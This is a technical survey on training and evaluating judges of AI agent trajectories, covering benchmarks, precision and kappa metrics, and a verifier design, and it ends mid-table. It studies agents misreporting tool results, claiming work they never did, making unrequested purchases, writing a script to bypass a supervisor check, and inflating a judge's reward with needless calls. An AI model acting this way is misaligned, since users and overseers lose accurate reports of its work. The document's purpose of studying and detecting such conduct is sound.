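# Training specialised judges of AI agent trajectories

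## What a judge of agent trajectories does

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools or operating software. For example, it might search a flight database, read the results, and decide what to do next. A *rollout* is one run of an agent on a task, and a *trajectory* is the full record of that run, with the user's messages, the agent's text and actions, and whatever the environment returned. Developers collect many trajectories and need to know which attempts went well. A *judge* is a model that scores a trajectory or picks the better of two.

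Some agent tasks can be graded without a judge. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, compares the database at the end of each conversation with the correct end state. This works because every task was written to have exactly one correct outcome, which few real tasks have. Somebody also has to write a separate check for each task, and such checks can reject good work over minor details. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that named the right national park in a full sentence and failed because the check accepted only the park's name. Expert readers avoid that mistake, but they are slow and expensive.

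### One trajectory and what there is to check

In an invented example, a user asks an airline's agent for the cheapest flight from Chicago to Denver on 3 June, for less than $250 in total. The agent calls the search tool with the date in the wrong format and gets an error. It corrects the date, calls again, and receives three flights at $190, $215 and $240. It offers the $190 flight, which leaves at 7 a.m. The user then asks to leave after noon, on the same budget. The agent books the 1 p.m. flight at $215 and adds $40 travel insurance, which the user didn't request. The booking tool returns a confirmation with a total of $255. The agent then tells the user that it has booked the 1 p.m. flight for a total of $215.

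That last message reads well. The trouble is further up.

| What to check | Where the evidence is | This trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding: do the agent's statements match the tool output? | Booking confirmation | No. The tool returned $255 and the agent reported $215 |
| Constraints: does the result meet the request as it now stands? | Both user messages | Afternoon departure, yes; budget, no |
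| Recovery: did the agent deal sensibly with the error? | The error and the call after it | Yes. It fixed the date before trying again |
| Side effects: did the agent do anything nobody requested? | Arguments of the booking call | Yes, the insurance |
| Final state: what is true in the world afterwards? | Reservation database | A seat on a suitable flight, plus an unwanted policy |

The *rubric*, the written list of criteria by which a judge scores, sets how much each fault should count. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point scale for planning tasks. A trajectory scores 1 if the agent attributes to a tool any fact that the tool's output contradicts, while one with one or two redundant calls still earns a 4. On that scale, the misreported total alone would bring the booking's score down to 1.

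Side effects are hard to cover in a rubric because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do unasked. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, therefore check the trajectory for them in a separate pass. They assume that users will accept a rounded price but not a warranty they didn't request.

The final state can mislead a judge, and the record of a run may not include it. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent may reach the correct database state and still have broken the rules, for instance by processing a return before the customer confirmed it. *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a judge that inspects the live machine after the agent stops. In one of its cases, the user wanted one video and the agent recorded three clips. The extra clips appeared only in the device's media store, and two other judges passed the run.

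Rosset and colleagues use two separate labels. An *outcome label* records whether the user's goal was achieved, yes or no. A *process label* records how well the agent acted along the way. In their system, it is the share of available points the agent earned on the criteria that apply. If every afternoon flight had sold out and the agent had reported this honestly, the outcome would be a failure, but the agent could still get full marks for process. The booking above is a failed outcome with partial credit for process.

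### Whole trajectories, final answers and single steps

Judges of chat models compare only the replies to a prompt, because there is nothing else to compare. An agent's final message, however, describes work done elsewhere, and that description may be wrong. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only the outcome caught 34% of the faults in runs where the agent had used the wrong tool, while judges that read the steps caught all of them.

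Reading the agent's steps can also lead a judge into error. *BabelJudge* (2026) names two biases: a judge may prefer the longer trajectory whether or not the extra steps add anything, and it may miss wrong argument values in a tool call. The agent's own commentary can also mislead the judge. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that tried several times to apply a search filter, never managed it, and then wrote that it had. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

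Judging a single step is a different task, which *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines formally. Let x be the user's instruction, a₁, a₂, … the agent's actions, and o₁, o₂, … what the environment returned. The full trajectory is ((a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T)). At step t, the step judge receives only the history so far, h_t = (x, a₁, o₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}), and chooses between two candidates for the next action. Researchers call this kind of judge a process reward model.

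A step judge scores a step without seeing what happens next. It should mark down the badly formatted date in the booking, but a judge of the whole trajectory should give that error little weight because the agent fixed it one call later. Steps that are acceptable individually can also add up to a failure. A $215 flight and a $40 policy each fit the budget but together exceed it, which a judge can find only by adding the prices. The judge of a whole trajectory has to connect facts that may be dozens of steps apart and then decide which of them matter.

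### The forms a judge takes

The simplest judge is a prompted language model, a general model that receives instructions, the trajectory and often a rubric, and writes a verdict. A *reward model* is a judge trained to supply the signal used to select or train another model. It is either scalar, giving each trajectory one number and no explanation, or generative, writing its verdict as text, often after some reasoning.

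A judge that answers in words can also give a numerical score. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) have a language model answer with a single word for success or failure, then read the probabilities it assigned to the two words. They divide the probability of "success" by the sum of both to get a score between 0 and 1.

Judges also differ in what they have learned from, which matters more for training. A *general-purpose judge* has not been trained on agent trajectories. The term covers prompted language models and reward models trained on chat preferences. A *specialised judge* has learned from labelled trajectories or steps. The labels may be outcomes or *preference pairs*, each of which consists of two trajectories for the same task and a note of which is better.

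Learning from such comparisons predates language-model agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They fitted a reward function to the choices and trained the agent to maximise it. With about an hour of human feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They note that Akrour and colleagues had earlier collected preferences over whole trajectories.

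A judge can score one trajectory at a time, which gives an absolute verdict, or compare two. A comparison shows which attempt was better even if both failed, so it cannot by itself give a success rate. When comparing, the judge does not need to keep a fixed standard across tasks, but the input must include two long records, and their order can affect the result.

Researchers deal with order by running each pair twice, the second time reversed, but papers score the two runs differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues average the two results, so a judge that always picks the first trajectory gets 50%. *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. Under that rule, the same judge gets 0%, and one that guesses at random on each run gets 25%. A scalar reward model scores each candidate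 alone, so order cannot affect it, and random scoring would get 50% under either rule.

### Four uses, and how to measure errors

In evaluation, developers estimate how often an agent succeeds from the share of its trajectories that the judge passes. In data filtering, they use the judge's assessments to choose which trajectories to keep as training examples. In *best-of-N selection*, the agent attempts one task N times and the developer keeps the attempt that the judge ranks highest. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score is the reward, and training adjusts the *policy* (the agent model being trained) to increase it.

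One judge often does several of these jobs. *CUA-Universe* (2026), an environment for agents that operate computers, uses the same judge to produce its main score and to filter training data. *ParaAgent* (2026) uses a large Qwen model to reward answers during reinforcement learning. In an earlier check on 100 trajectories, the model's verdicts matched human labels 81% to 89% of the time, depending on the question asked.

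Such agreement figures don't show whether a judge tends to reject successes or pass failures. Rejecting successes makes the agent look worse than it is and discards useful training data, as *AgentHorizon* (2026) notes, while passing failures has the opposite effect. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats passing failures as the worse error because it inflates reported success, hides regressions and favours bad policies during optimisation.

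In a hypothetical set of 100 trajectories, 30 succeed. The judge passes 36, including 25 of the successes. It therefore passes 11 failures, rejects 5 successes, and correctly rejects 59 failures.

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | What share of passed trajectories succeeded? | 25/36 = 69% |
| Recall | What share of successes did the judge pass? | 25/30 = 83% |
| False positive rate | What share of failures did the judge pass? | 11/70 = 16% |
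| Cohen's kappa | How far does agreement with the truth exceed chance? | 0.64 |

Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the largest possible agreement above chance. The judge agrees with the truth on 84 of 100 trajectories. Two raters who passed 36% and 30% of trajectories at random would agree on 0.36 × 0.30 + 0.64 × 0.70, or 55.6%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.64. A judge that rejected every trajectory would agree with the truth 70% of the time but have a kappa of 0, so plain accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when the agent is weak.

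Two further measures require scores as well as verdicts. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5. The 30 successes and 70 failures form 2,100 such pairs, so if the success scores higher in 1,890 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the stated probability of success and the actual rate. Suppose the judge gives the 36 trajectories it passed an average probability of 85%, and 69% of them succeeded. It gives the 64 it rejected an average of 10%, and 8% of them succeeded. Weighted by group size, the error is about 7 percentage points. Halving every score would increase the calibration error but not change the AUROC, which depends only on how the scores are ranked.

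A judge's precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. On harder tasks where only 10 in 100 trajectories succeed, the same judge's precision drops to about 37%, even though its recall and false positive rate are unchanged, so most of the filtered training data would be failures.

Papers also use different denominators for the false-negative rate. *CUA-Universe* reports a rate of 5.2% because 25 of 480 rejected trajectories were full successes. The term usually means the share of successes that the judge rejected. In the invented case, the first definition would give 8% and the second 17%.

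A judge with a good AUROC may still be of little help in best-of-N selection, which requires choosing among attempts at one task. Gan and colleagues found that attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A judge could therefore score well on trajectories pooled from many tasks largely by telling easy tasks from hard ones.

### The proposal to train special judges

Three groups have concluded that agents need specially trained judges. Wang and colleagues built Plan-RewardBench, which contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories from tool-using agents. It includes many *hard negatives*, worse trajectories that resemble the better ones in length, style and format. The best judge they tested chose correctly about 70% of the time, and they infer that judges need specialised training on whole trajectories. Li and colleagues argue that a lack of reward models built for tool calls is holding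 agents back, and trained a family of such models, ToolRM. A different group, also Li and colleagues, found in *ToolPRMBench* that larger general models judge better, but concluded that scale is not enough without special training.

The proposal assumes that general-purpose judges fall short on agent trajectories and that training will fix this. The second claim can be false even if the first is true. A judge may fail because its rubric is vague or because it wasn't shown the decisive screenshot. Rosset and colleagues report agreement at the level of human annotators after redesigning the rubric and the way the judge receives screenshots, without training the judge. The trajectory may also lack the information needed to judge it. Gan and colleagues found that no judge, trained or not, had any success on code repairs whose outcome depended on tests that never appeared in the trajectory.

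Training can also make sense when the first claim is false. If a general judge is good enough but expensive, a small trained judge that does nearly as well may be worth having just because it costs less.

Wang and colleagues tested judges on whole trajectories but trained none. The other two groups trained judges, but ToolRM compares single responses cut out of trajectories, and the judges in *ToolPRMBench* compare single actions. None of the three papers shows that training on whole trajectories produces a better judge of whole trajectories than the best untrained alternative.

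## How well general-purpose judges do on agent trajectories

General-purpose judges make many mistakes on agent trajectories. When they choose the better of two similar attempts, even the best are wrong on about three pairs in ten. When they grade a single attempt as pass or fail, judges from early 2025 passed too many failed attempts, while several leading models of 2026 reject many successful ones.

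### Choosing the better of two trajectories

Plan-RewardBench tests the first skill. Most of the trajectories in its 1,171 pairs are ordinary agent runs, and the rest are deliberately damaged versions. The pairs cover planning (484), recovery from tool errors (361), requests the available tools can't help with (275), and harmful requests the agent should refuse (51). Wang and colleagues averaged each language-model judge's results over both orders of each pair, so guessing scores 50%.

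| Judge | Hard multi-turn planning (73 pairs) | Error recovery (361) | Unhelpful tools (275) | Refusals (51) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 68.77% | 73.75% | 63.73% | 55.88% | 69.96% |
| INF-ORM 70B (scalar) | 65.03% | 69.78% | 66.91% | 58.53% | 69.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.53% | 67.31% | 75.55% | 78.43% | 69.07% |
| GPT-5 | 45.82% | 69.39% | 69.73% | 84.80% | 68.54% |
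| Qwen3-4B | 60.21% | 68.70% | 60.27% | 57.35% | 67.40% |

Alibaba's Qwen-Plus has the best average, but the top nine judges are within 1.5 points of each other. With this many pairs, the standard error of an average near 70% is about 1.6 points, so their order means little. The averaging method matters more, because planning counts as four of the seven groups and the 51 refusals weigh as much as the 361 recovery pairs. Without the refusals, Qwen-Plus would average 72.3% and GPT-5 65.8%.

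The differences within a group are more informative, even with such small samples. For a judge that is right about half the time, one standard error is roughly 6 points on 73 pairs and 7 points on 51. GPT-5's 45.82% on hard multi-turn planning is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, while its 84.80% on refusals is far above chance. Qwen-Plus shows the reverse pattern. A developer who picked a judge by its average score could get one that is nearly useless for their task.

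For comparison, two human annotators independently chose the better trajectory in a sample of pairs. Their kappa ranged from 0.71 on planning to 0.86 on refusals, which corresponds to agreeing on roughly 86% and 93% of pairs. This suggests that people find these choices easier than the judges do, but it only measures agreement between the annotators. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the annotators' first choices matched the benchmark's labels, which came from language models.

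Some of the pairs are also very close in quality. In one planning example, both agents solve the user's equations correctly, but the worse one adds up three numbers a second time. In another, a user asks about storms near Tampa Bay. Both agents can only search for wallpapers, and both falsely claim to have other tools that might help. The worse one also asks which weather website the user prefers. A judge that picks the wrong agent in either pair hasn't mistaken a failure for a success, so a 30% error rate on Plan-RewardBench doesn't mean a judge would misreport the outcomes of 30% of trajectories.

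First place is also weak evidence of a judge's quality because judges may favour their own writing. Qwen-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-R1 generated some of the trajectories and were later tested as judges, and GPT-5 wrote some of the damaged versions. Wang and colleagues kept the generating models separate from the models that labelled the pairs, but not from the models they tested. Favouring its own writing could raise or lower a judge's score, depending on how often its own trajectory was the better one.

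### Four recurrent errors

Wang and colleagues also examined the judges' mistakes and describe four patterns. They don't count them, so their frequency is unknown.

Judges often reward needless tool calls. For the question about storms, a judge with this bias would prefer an agent that ran a wallpaper search before answering over one that said immediately that it had no weather tool. If such a judge supplied the reward in training, the agent could raise its score by making irrelevant calls.

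Weaker judges miss it when a user changes a constraint. In the flight booking described earlier, the user first accepted any departure time and then asked to leave after noon. A judge that gives credit for completed tool calls could prefer an agent that smoothly booked the 7 a.m. flight, as the original request allowed, to one that struggled but found an afternoon seat.

Judges sometimes credit an agent for repeating a failed request unchanged, as if it had fixed the problem. One pair of trajectories involves a drawing tool that rejects a colour because a value is missing. The better agent reads the error message, adds the value and succeeds. The other agent asks for the finished image, receives only a header line, and sends exactly the same request again. Judges do distinguish fixes from repeats to some extent, since error recovery is one of the groups where they do better. The top score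 in that group was 75.35%, from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model.

Finally, Wang and colleagues found that judges often fail to mark down a late safety violation when many useful turns come before it. In one long conversation, an agent helps hospital staff with checklists and a faulty dashboard. The user then asks for a script to switch off a security check that requires a supervisor's badge. The better of two agents refuses, and the other writes the script. Wang and colleagues also found cases where judges preferred an agent that declined because it lacked the tools over one that declined because the request was unsafe.

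### Whether length is the problem

According to the paper's abstract, judges get much worse on long trajectories. The evidence is a plot of accuracy against input length. Accuracy is fairly steady below 4,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and drops sharply above 32,000, where several judges do worse than chance.

Very few pairs are that long, though. The longest single trajectory has 29,622 tokens, including the tool descriptions, and even in hard multi-turn planning the average is only about 6,500. A scalar model takes one trajectory at a time, so its input never reaches 32,000 tokens. The input to a judge that takes both together reaches that length only when a pair contains two of the longest trajectories. The collapse at the far end of the plot must therefore be based on very few pairs.

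Counting turns instead of tokens gives a different picture.

| Turns | Language-model judges | Scalar models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Language-model judges do better on trajectories above 30 turns than on those below six. Scalar models fall almost to chance on the longest trajectories, which is some support for the claim that length makes judging harder. But turn count is confounded with task type. The pairs with unhelpful tools have a median of two turns, so they dominate the shortest band, and many judges do poorly on them for reasons unrelated to length.

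A cleaner test would change only the length. *BabelJudge* includes one that adds repeated steps to a correct trajectory and checks whether the judge prefers the padded version. It also defines eight other kinds of damage, such as a corrupted argument or an invented tool. However, it reports no results for trajectories, so the bias towards longer trajectories that it names is still a hypothesis in that paper. Its published measurements come from one 7-billion-parameter model judging text answers. The model preferred a padded answer 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi.

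Results on other long inputs suggest that length hurts some judges much more than others. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared general language models with decision models, which return a probability for a fixed question without writing any text. In one test, the models judged pairs of answers to questions about contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 scored between 73% and 89% at every length, with no steady decline. Kev-4B, a small decision model, fell from 78% at 4,000 tokens to 56% at 32,000. These inputs weren't agent trajectories, but the results show that a strong judge's accuracy doesn't have to collapse at the lengths where it appears to in Plan-RewardBench.

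### Passing or failing a single trajectory

AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., April 2025) tested 12 judges against expert labels on 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites. The experts recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it risked unwanted side effects, and whether it repeated itself. When two experts labelled the same trajectory, they agreed on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

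No judge reached 70% precision. The best was GPT-4o, which received the agent's reasoning and actions and a text version of the final page. It had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. Its precision was 94.6% on the basic office tasks but 63.0% on the harder version of those tasks.

Errors of this size can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, the experts found that a GPT-4o agent succeeded 42.3% of the time and a Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge put their success rates at 50.0% and 52.6%, overstating both and reversing the agents' order.

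Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting the agent's account of its work. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In a third, the agent found the driving time the user wanted but reported the task as impossible. The judge picked up the driving time on the screen but missed the agent's report.

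These judges are now old. Subramanian ran newer ones on 292 trajectories from the same collection. The experts labelled 32% of these trajectories as successes.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 0.874 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 0.933 |
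| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 88.0% | 0.887 |

The four general language models pass far fewer failed trajectories than GPT-4o did, but they reject many more successful ones. The percentages imply that Opus 5.5 passed 56 trajectories, 50 of them correctly, and rejected another 42 that the experts had marked as successes. A developer who used it to measure these agents would report a success rate of 19% instead of 32%. The same judge would be quite useful for filtering training data, because nine in ten of the examples it kept would be good. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the retest covered fewer kinds of task, shortened the agent's reasoning and included no screenshots.

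Much of the difference in recall comes from the judges' different thresholds for passing a trajectory. Kev-4B has the highest recall in the table, but when Subramanian raised its threshold until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, its recall dropped to 29.3%. Opus 5.5 has the best AUROC, so it ranks successes above failures more reliably than the other judges, and a lower threshold would recover some of the successes it rejects. A developer could lower the threshold without training anything, but would need some labelled trajectories to choose it.

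Some of the experts' labels may also be wrong. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 trajectories that the AgentRewardBench annotators had marked as successes, and the expert considered 8 of them failures. In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a mobile screenshot. If 8 in 30 of all the labelled successes were really failures, a perfect judge would reject about 27% of them and appear to have a recall of only 73%. Some of the newer judges' apparent mistakes may therefore be correct judgements. Thirty trajectories and one expert are too few to say how many, and the true rate of mislabelled successes could plausibly be between about 12% and 46%.

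Side effects remain hard to detect. Lù and colleagues reported a precision of about 7% for GPT-4o mini. In Subramanian's sample, 19 of the 292 trajectories had side effects, so a judge that flagged every trajectory would have had a precision of 6.5%. If side effects were about as common in the full set, GPT-4o mini did little better than that. The newer language models reach F1 scores of 27% to 34%, compared with about 12% for flagging everything. F1 is high only if precision and recall both are. These scores are still far too low to rely on, and 19 cases are too few to rank the models. Repetition is much easier to detect, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%, perhaps because it is visible in the list of actions and doesn't require judging what the user would have wanted.

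### Judging the steps

Judges of single steps show a similar split between what they can see in the record and what they have to infer. *OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from Plan-RewardBench's) collected more than 67,000 human labels on agents' steps in 305 long computer tasks. It divided the tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depended on the ones before it. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal it served, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

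They then gave whole trajectories, with up to hundreds of screenshots, to three sizes of GPT-5.6. Models from other companies couldn't accept such large requests. The table shows the largest version, Sol, at its highest reasoning setting. Each score is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". The human column comes from a second person who labelled independently.

| Question about the step | Second human | GPT-5.6 Sol |
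|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it serve? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognising a finished subgoal. Its estimates of the share of subgoals completed were off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the second human. It is much worse at judging whether a subgoal is feasible. It scored 61.9, not very far above the roughly 46 that a judge would get by calling every subgoal feasible.

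Sol was too optimistic about whether tasks were feasible, and more so with more reasoning. The annotators marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% at the highest reasoning setting. OSWorld-Pro suggests that feasibility and progress may be partly matters of opinion, since a menu option that seems missing may be in a submenu that nobody has opened. But the two annotators agreed with each other far more often than Sol agreed with them.

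GPT-5.6 may already be good enough for reporting how far agents get, once somebody has broken the task into checkable parts. Agreement with humans can be high on other narrow questions too. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 matched human decisions on individual rubric items 96% of the time. But if a developer uses the judge to reward each step for moving the task forward, the judge's errors about progress would directly affect the training signal.

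Finding the step at which a run went wrong is harder still, even for people. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared several judges and a human on 30 failed trajectories, with 10 decoys mixed in. The human gave exactly the same answer as Claude Opus 5.5 on 15 of the 30 failures, but the same answer as GPT-6 Astra on only 5. Opus 5.5 found no mistake in 11 of the failed runs, and the human found none in 7. Only 2 of the 23 steps that the human blamed fell inside the interval that the paper identifies as decisive. When people and strong models disagree this much, a low agreement score doesn't show that the judge is wrong, and human labels would be a weak basis for training a better judge.

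### Faults planted in correct runs

Researchers can avoid most disputes about labels by inserting a known fault into a correct trajectory. The judge should flag the faulty version but not the original, and the difference between its flag rates on the two versions measures how well it detects such faults.

The outcome-only judge in *trajectory-judge* flagged the correct versions of the wrong-tool runs as often as the faulty ones, because the replies were identical. The 34% flag rate given earlier for wrong-tool runs therefore doesn't reflect any ability to detect the fault. Across all the fault-free runs, the judge's false alarm rate was 33%.

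The same 14-billion-parameter model did much better when it received the steps and an instruction to check each one. It caught every fault that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of 100 correct runs. It was still poor at checking the reply itself. The researchers inserted one of four invented promises into otherwise correct replies, and the judge caught one of the promises every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts. Under the same instructions, a smaller 8-billion-parameter model caught 99% of all faults but also flagged every correct run. It would rank above the larger model on the share of faults caught, even though flagging every correct run makes it useless as a judge.

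*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) applied the method to agents that work with patients' health records, using 416 faulty trajectories and six open-weight judges. When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct trajectories and couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it reduced detection of misreported clinical values by 18 percentage points. This fits the cases from AgentRewardBench in which judges accepted the agent's own account.

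One of the six judges was MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine. It did worse than the general-purpose model and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. So knowledge of the subject area doesn't by itself make a better judge. That is some evidence against simply using a domain-adapted model as a specialised judge, although MedGemma was trained in medicine and not in judging agents.

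A judge that catches every planted fault may still do badly on natural failures. Each planted fault is a single, clean edit, whereas real agents make several related mistakes and then explain them away.

### Failures by stronger agents

The agents in AgentRewardBench ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and their failures are often obvious. Developers now need to judge much better agents, and there is evidence that these are harder to judge.

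*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined code fixes by 35 agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The judges, which included GPT-6 Sol, assessed 8,743 cases in all. To control for task difficulty, it compared how often each judge accepted failed fixes from different agents on the same task. All three judges with complete results accepted failed fixes more often when they came from stronger agents. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and this task-adjusted acceptance rate was 0.76 to 0.87. The judges were also more likely to accept a failed fix when few other agents had solved the bug.

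The paper cautions that this is an association among publicly available agents and doesn't show that improving an agent causes the judge to err more. Even so, a developer who checks a judge on last year's agent and then uses it on this year's may get more false passes than they would expect from the check, and the better agent's success rate would be inflated the most.

*OSReward* (2026) found something similar among agents that operate computers. The leading judges looked adequate on the full benchmark, but on its hard subset the best scored below 70% and the average was 52%. They were far more likely to accept a failed run in which the agent declared success than to reject a real success. Subramanian found the opposite with the newer judges on AgentRewardBench. The two studies differ in their judges, inputs and tasks, so the cause is uncertain. One plausible reason is that newer agents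 write more convincing reports of work they haven't finished. Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient isn't fixed, so a developer has to measure it on the agents in question.

A stronger general model may not solve this. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) collected 321,648 judgments of tool calls at three levels of difficulty. On the hardest items, agreement with the benchmark was between 77% and 82% for judges without a reference answer, however capable they were. The paper attributes this ceiling to the task. The harder items are rewritten requests that keep their original reference solutions, so some may have become vague enough to allow other valid solutions. If so, neither a better judge nor training could fix the remaining disagreement.

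### What low scores imply about training

Wang and colleagues base their case for special training on how existing judges scored. They trained no judges and only propose training on the pairs as a possible use. Plan-RewardBench is therefore good evidence that general-purpose judges often fail to choose the better of two similar trajectories, but it only suggests that training would help.

Other explanations could also fit the scores. GPT-5 is much more capable than Qwen3-4B, yet it scored 14 points lower on hard multi-turn planning, so a lack of general ability probably doesn't fully explain the result. GPT-5 may weigh a redundant call differently from the models that labelled the pairs, in which case a clearer rubric might be enough to close the gap. Some of the labels may also be wrong, and a judge trained on them would learn the same errors.

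Settling the question would require training a judge on some of the tasks and comparing it on others with the best general-purpose judge, giving both the same rubric and the same view of each trajectory. The split would have to be by task because many of the worse trajectories are lightly edited copies of better ones, and a judge that had seen one version in training could recognise the other.

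## Improving a judge without training it

A judge can err because its input lacks the decisive evidence, because its instructions don't define failure, or because the model isn't capable enough. The wrong verdict looks the same in each case, but only a weakness in the model clearly calls for training. It makes sense to rule out the other two causes first, because they are usually easier to fix and because a judge trained on records that lack the evidence can only learn to guess.

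### Finding the cause of an error

The developer needs perhaps 100 trajectories that people have already labelled. The developer runs the judge on all of them and collects the cases where its verdict differs from the label. Somebody then rechecks each disputed label without seeing the judge's verdict, since the label may be wrong. To fix the errors that remain, the developer changes one thing at a time and reruns the judge after each change.

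| What corrects the verdict | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding evidence, such as a tool output or the final database record | Incomplete input | Change what the judge receives |
| Adding the rule that decides the case | Missing or vague criteria | Rewrite the rubric |
| Placing the decisive evidence next to the rule | The judge can't find the evidence in a long record | Split the judging into smaller steps |
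| None of these | The model can't make this judgement | Use a stronger model or train one |

Suppose a judge wrongly passes the flight booking described earlier. If it received only the conversation, it could not know that the total was $255, and adding the booking confirmation should correct the verdict. If it had the confirmation but treated the insurance as a sensible extra, the rubric needs a line about unrequested purchases. If it still passes the run with both the confirmation and that line, the developer could show it just the $255 total and the $250 limit. If the judge now fails the run, it can compare the two prices but lost track of them in the full record. If it still passes the run, changing the input or rubric probably won't fix the problem.

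Human reviewers can speed up the work of improving a judge. If a reviewer who sees exactly what the judge sees can't decide either, the judge isn't being given the evidence it needs. If two reviewers often disagree when applying the same rubric, the criteria are unclear.

A repair also has to pass a second test on new trajectories, including successful ones, because a rule that catches one more failure may also reject good work. The judge's score can also vary between runs with the same prompt, so a single run can't show that a small change helped. Rosset and colleagues found that kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across such runs, mostly because the judge wrote a slightly different rubric each time.

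### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built the Universal Verifier, a judge for web agents, by working through errors in this way. It is a fixed sequence of prompts to a general model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, and involves no training.

The judge first writes a rubric from the user's request alone, before seeing what the agent did. An early version wrote the rubric and scored the trajectory in a single call, and the model tended to invent criteria the agent had already met.

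Rubrics also tended to include criteria the user had not asked for. In one task, the user wanted a live music event in Nashville and some songs by its performers. The old rubric also gave points for the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those three criteria, it earned 5 of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues estimate informally that better rubrics produced about half of the improvement in kappa.

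The rubric must also avoid punishing one mistake several times. In another task, the agent had to find the boy-band member with the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier deducts points for the wrong choice, but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth, which was reasonable given that choice. The outcome still counts as a failure because the user got the wrong answer. Some criteria are conditional, such as the price of a window seat, which counts only if a direct flight exists. If there is none, the verifier removes that criterion from the total.

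Next, the Universal Verifier scores the rubric using only the text of the agent's actions. It then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each. For example, if the task is to find the face wash that a men's magazine recommends and buy it on Amazon, the magazine pages go with the first criterion and the checkout page with the last. Some earlier judges put all the screenshots into one prompt, where a crucial detail is easy to miss. Others looked only at the last few, which in this example could confirm that the agent had picked a product, but not that it was the recommended one.

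The verifier extracts the relevant facts from the selected screenshots, checks the rubric's assumptions against them, and scores the whole rubric again. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the verifier relies on the screenshot. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page it had visited gave 2.8%. Scoring twice, first without the screenshots and then with them, helps to expose such claims. The verifier doesn't require explicit proof of everything. For example, if no page shows a way to book online, the agent may report that online booking isn't available.

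The verifier then checks for side effects in a separate pass. In one run, for example, the agent added a car part to the shopping cart when the user wanted to compare shipping options for it. Finally, the verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. This verdict is the outcome label, and the rubric score is the process label.

### How much the redesign helped

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two existing judges on 140 trajectories that their own experts had labelled. WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge receives the list of actions and a selection of relevant screenshots, but not the final answer. The table gives results for judging whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

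| Judge | Model | Kappa | False positive rate | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
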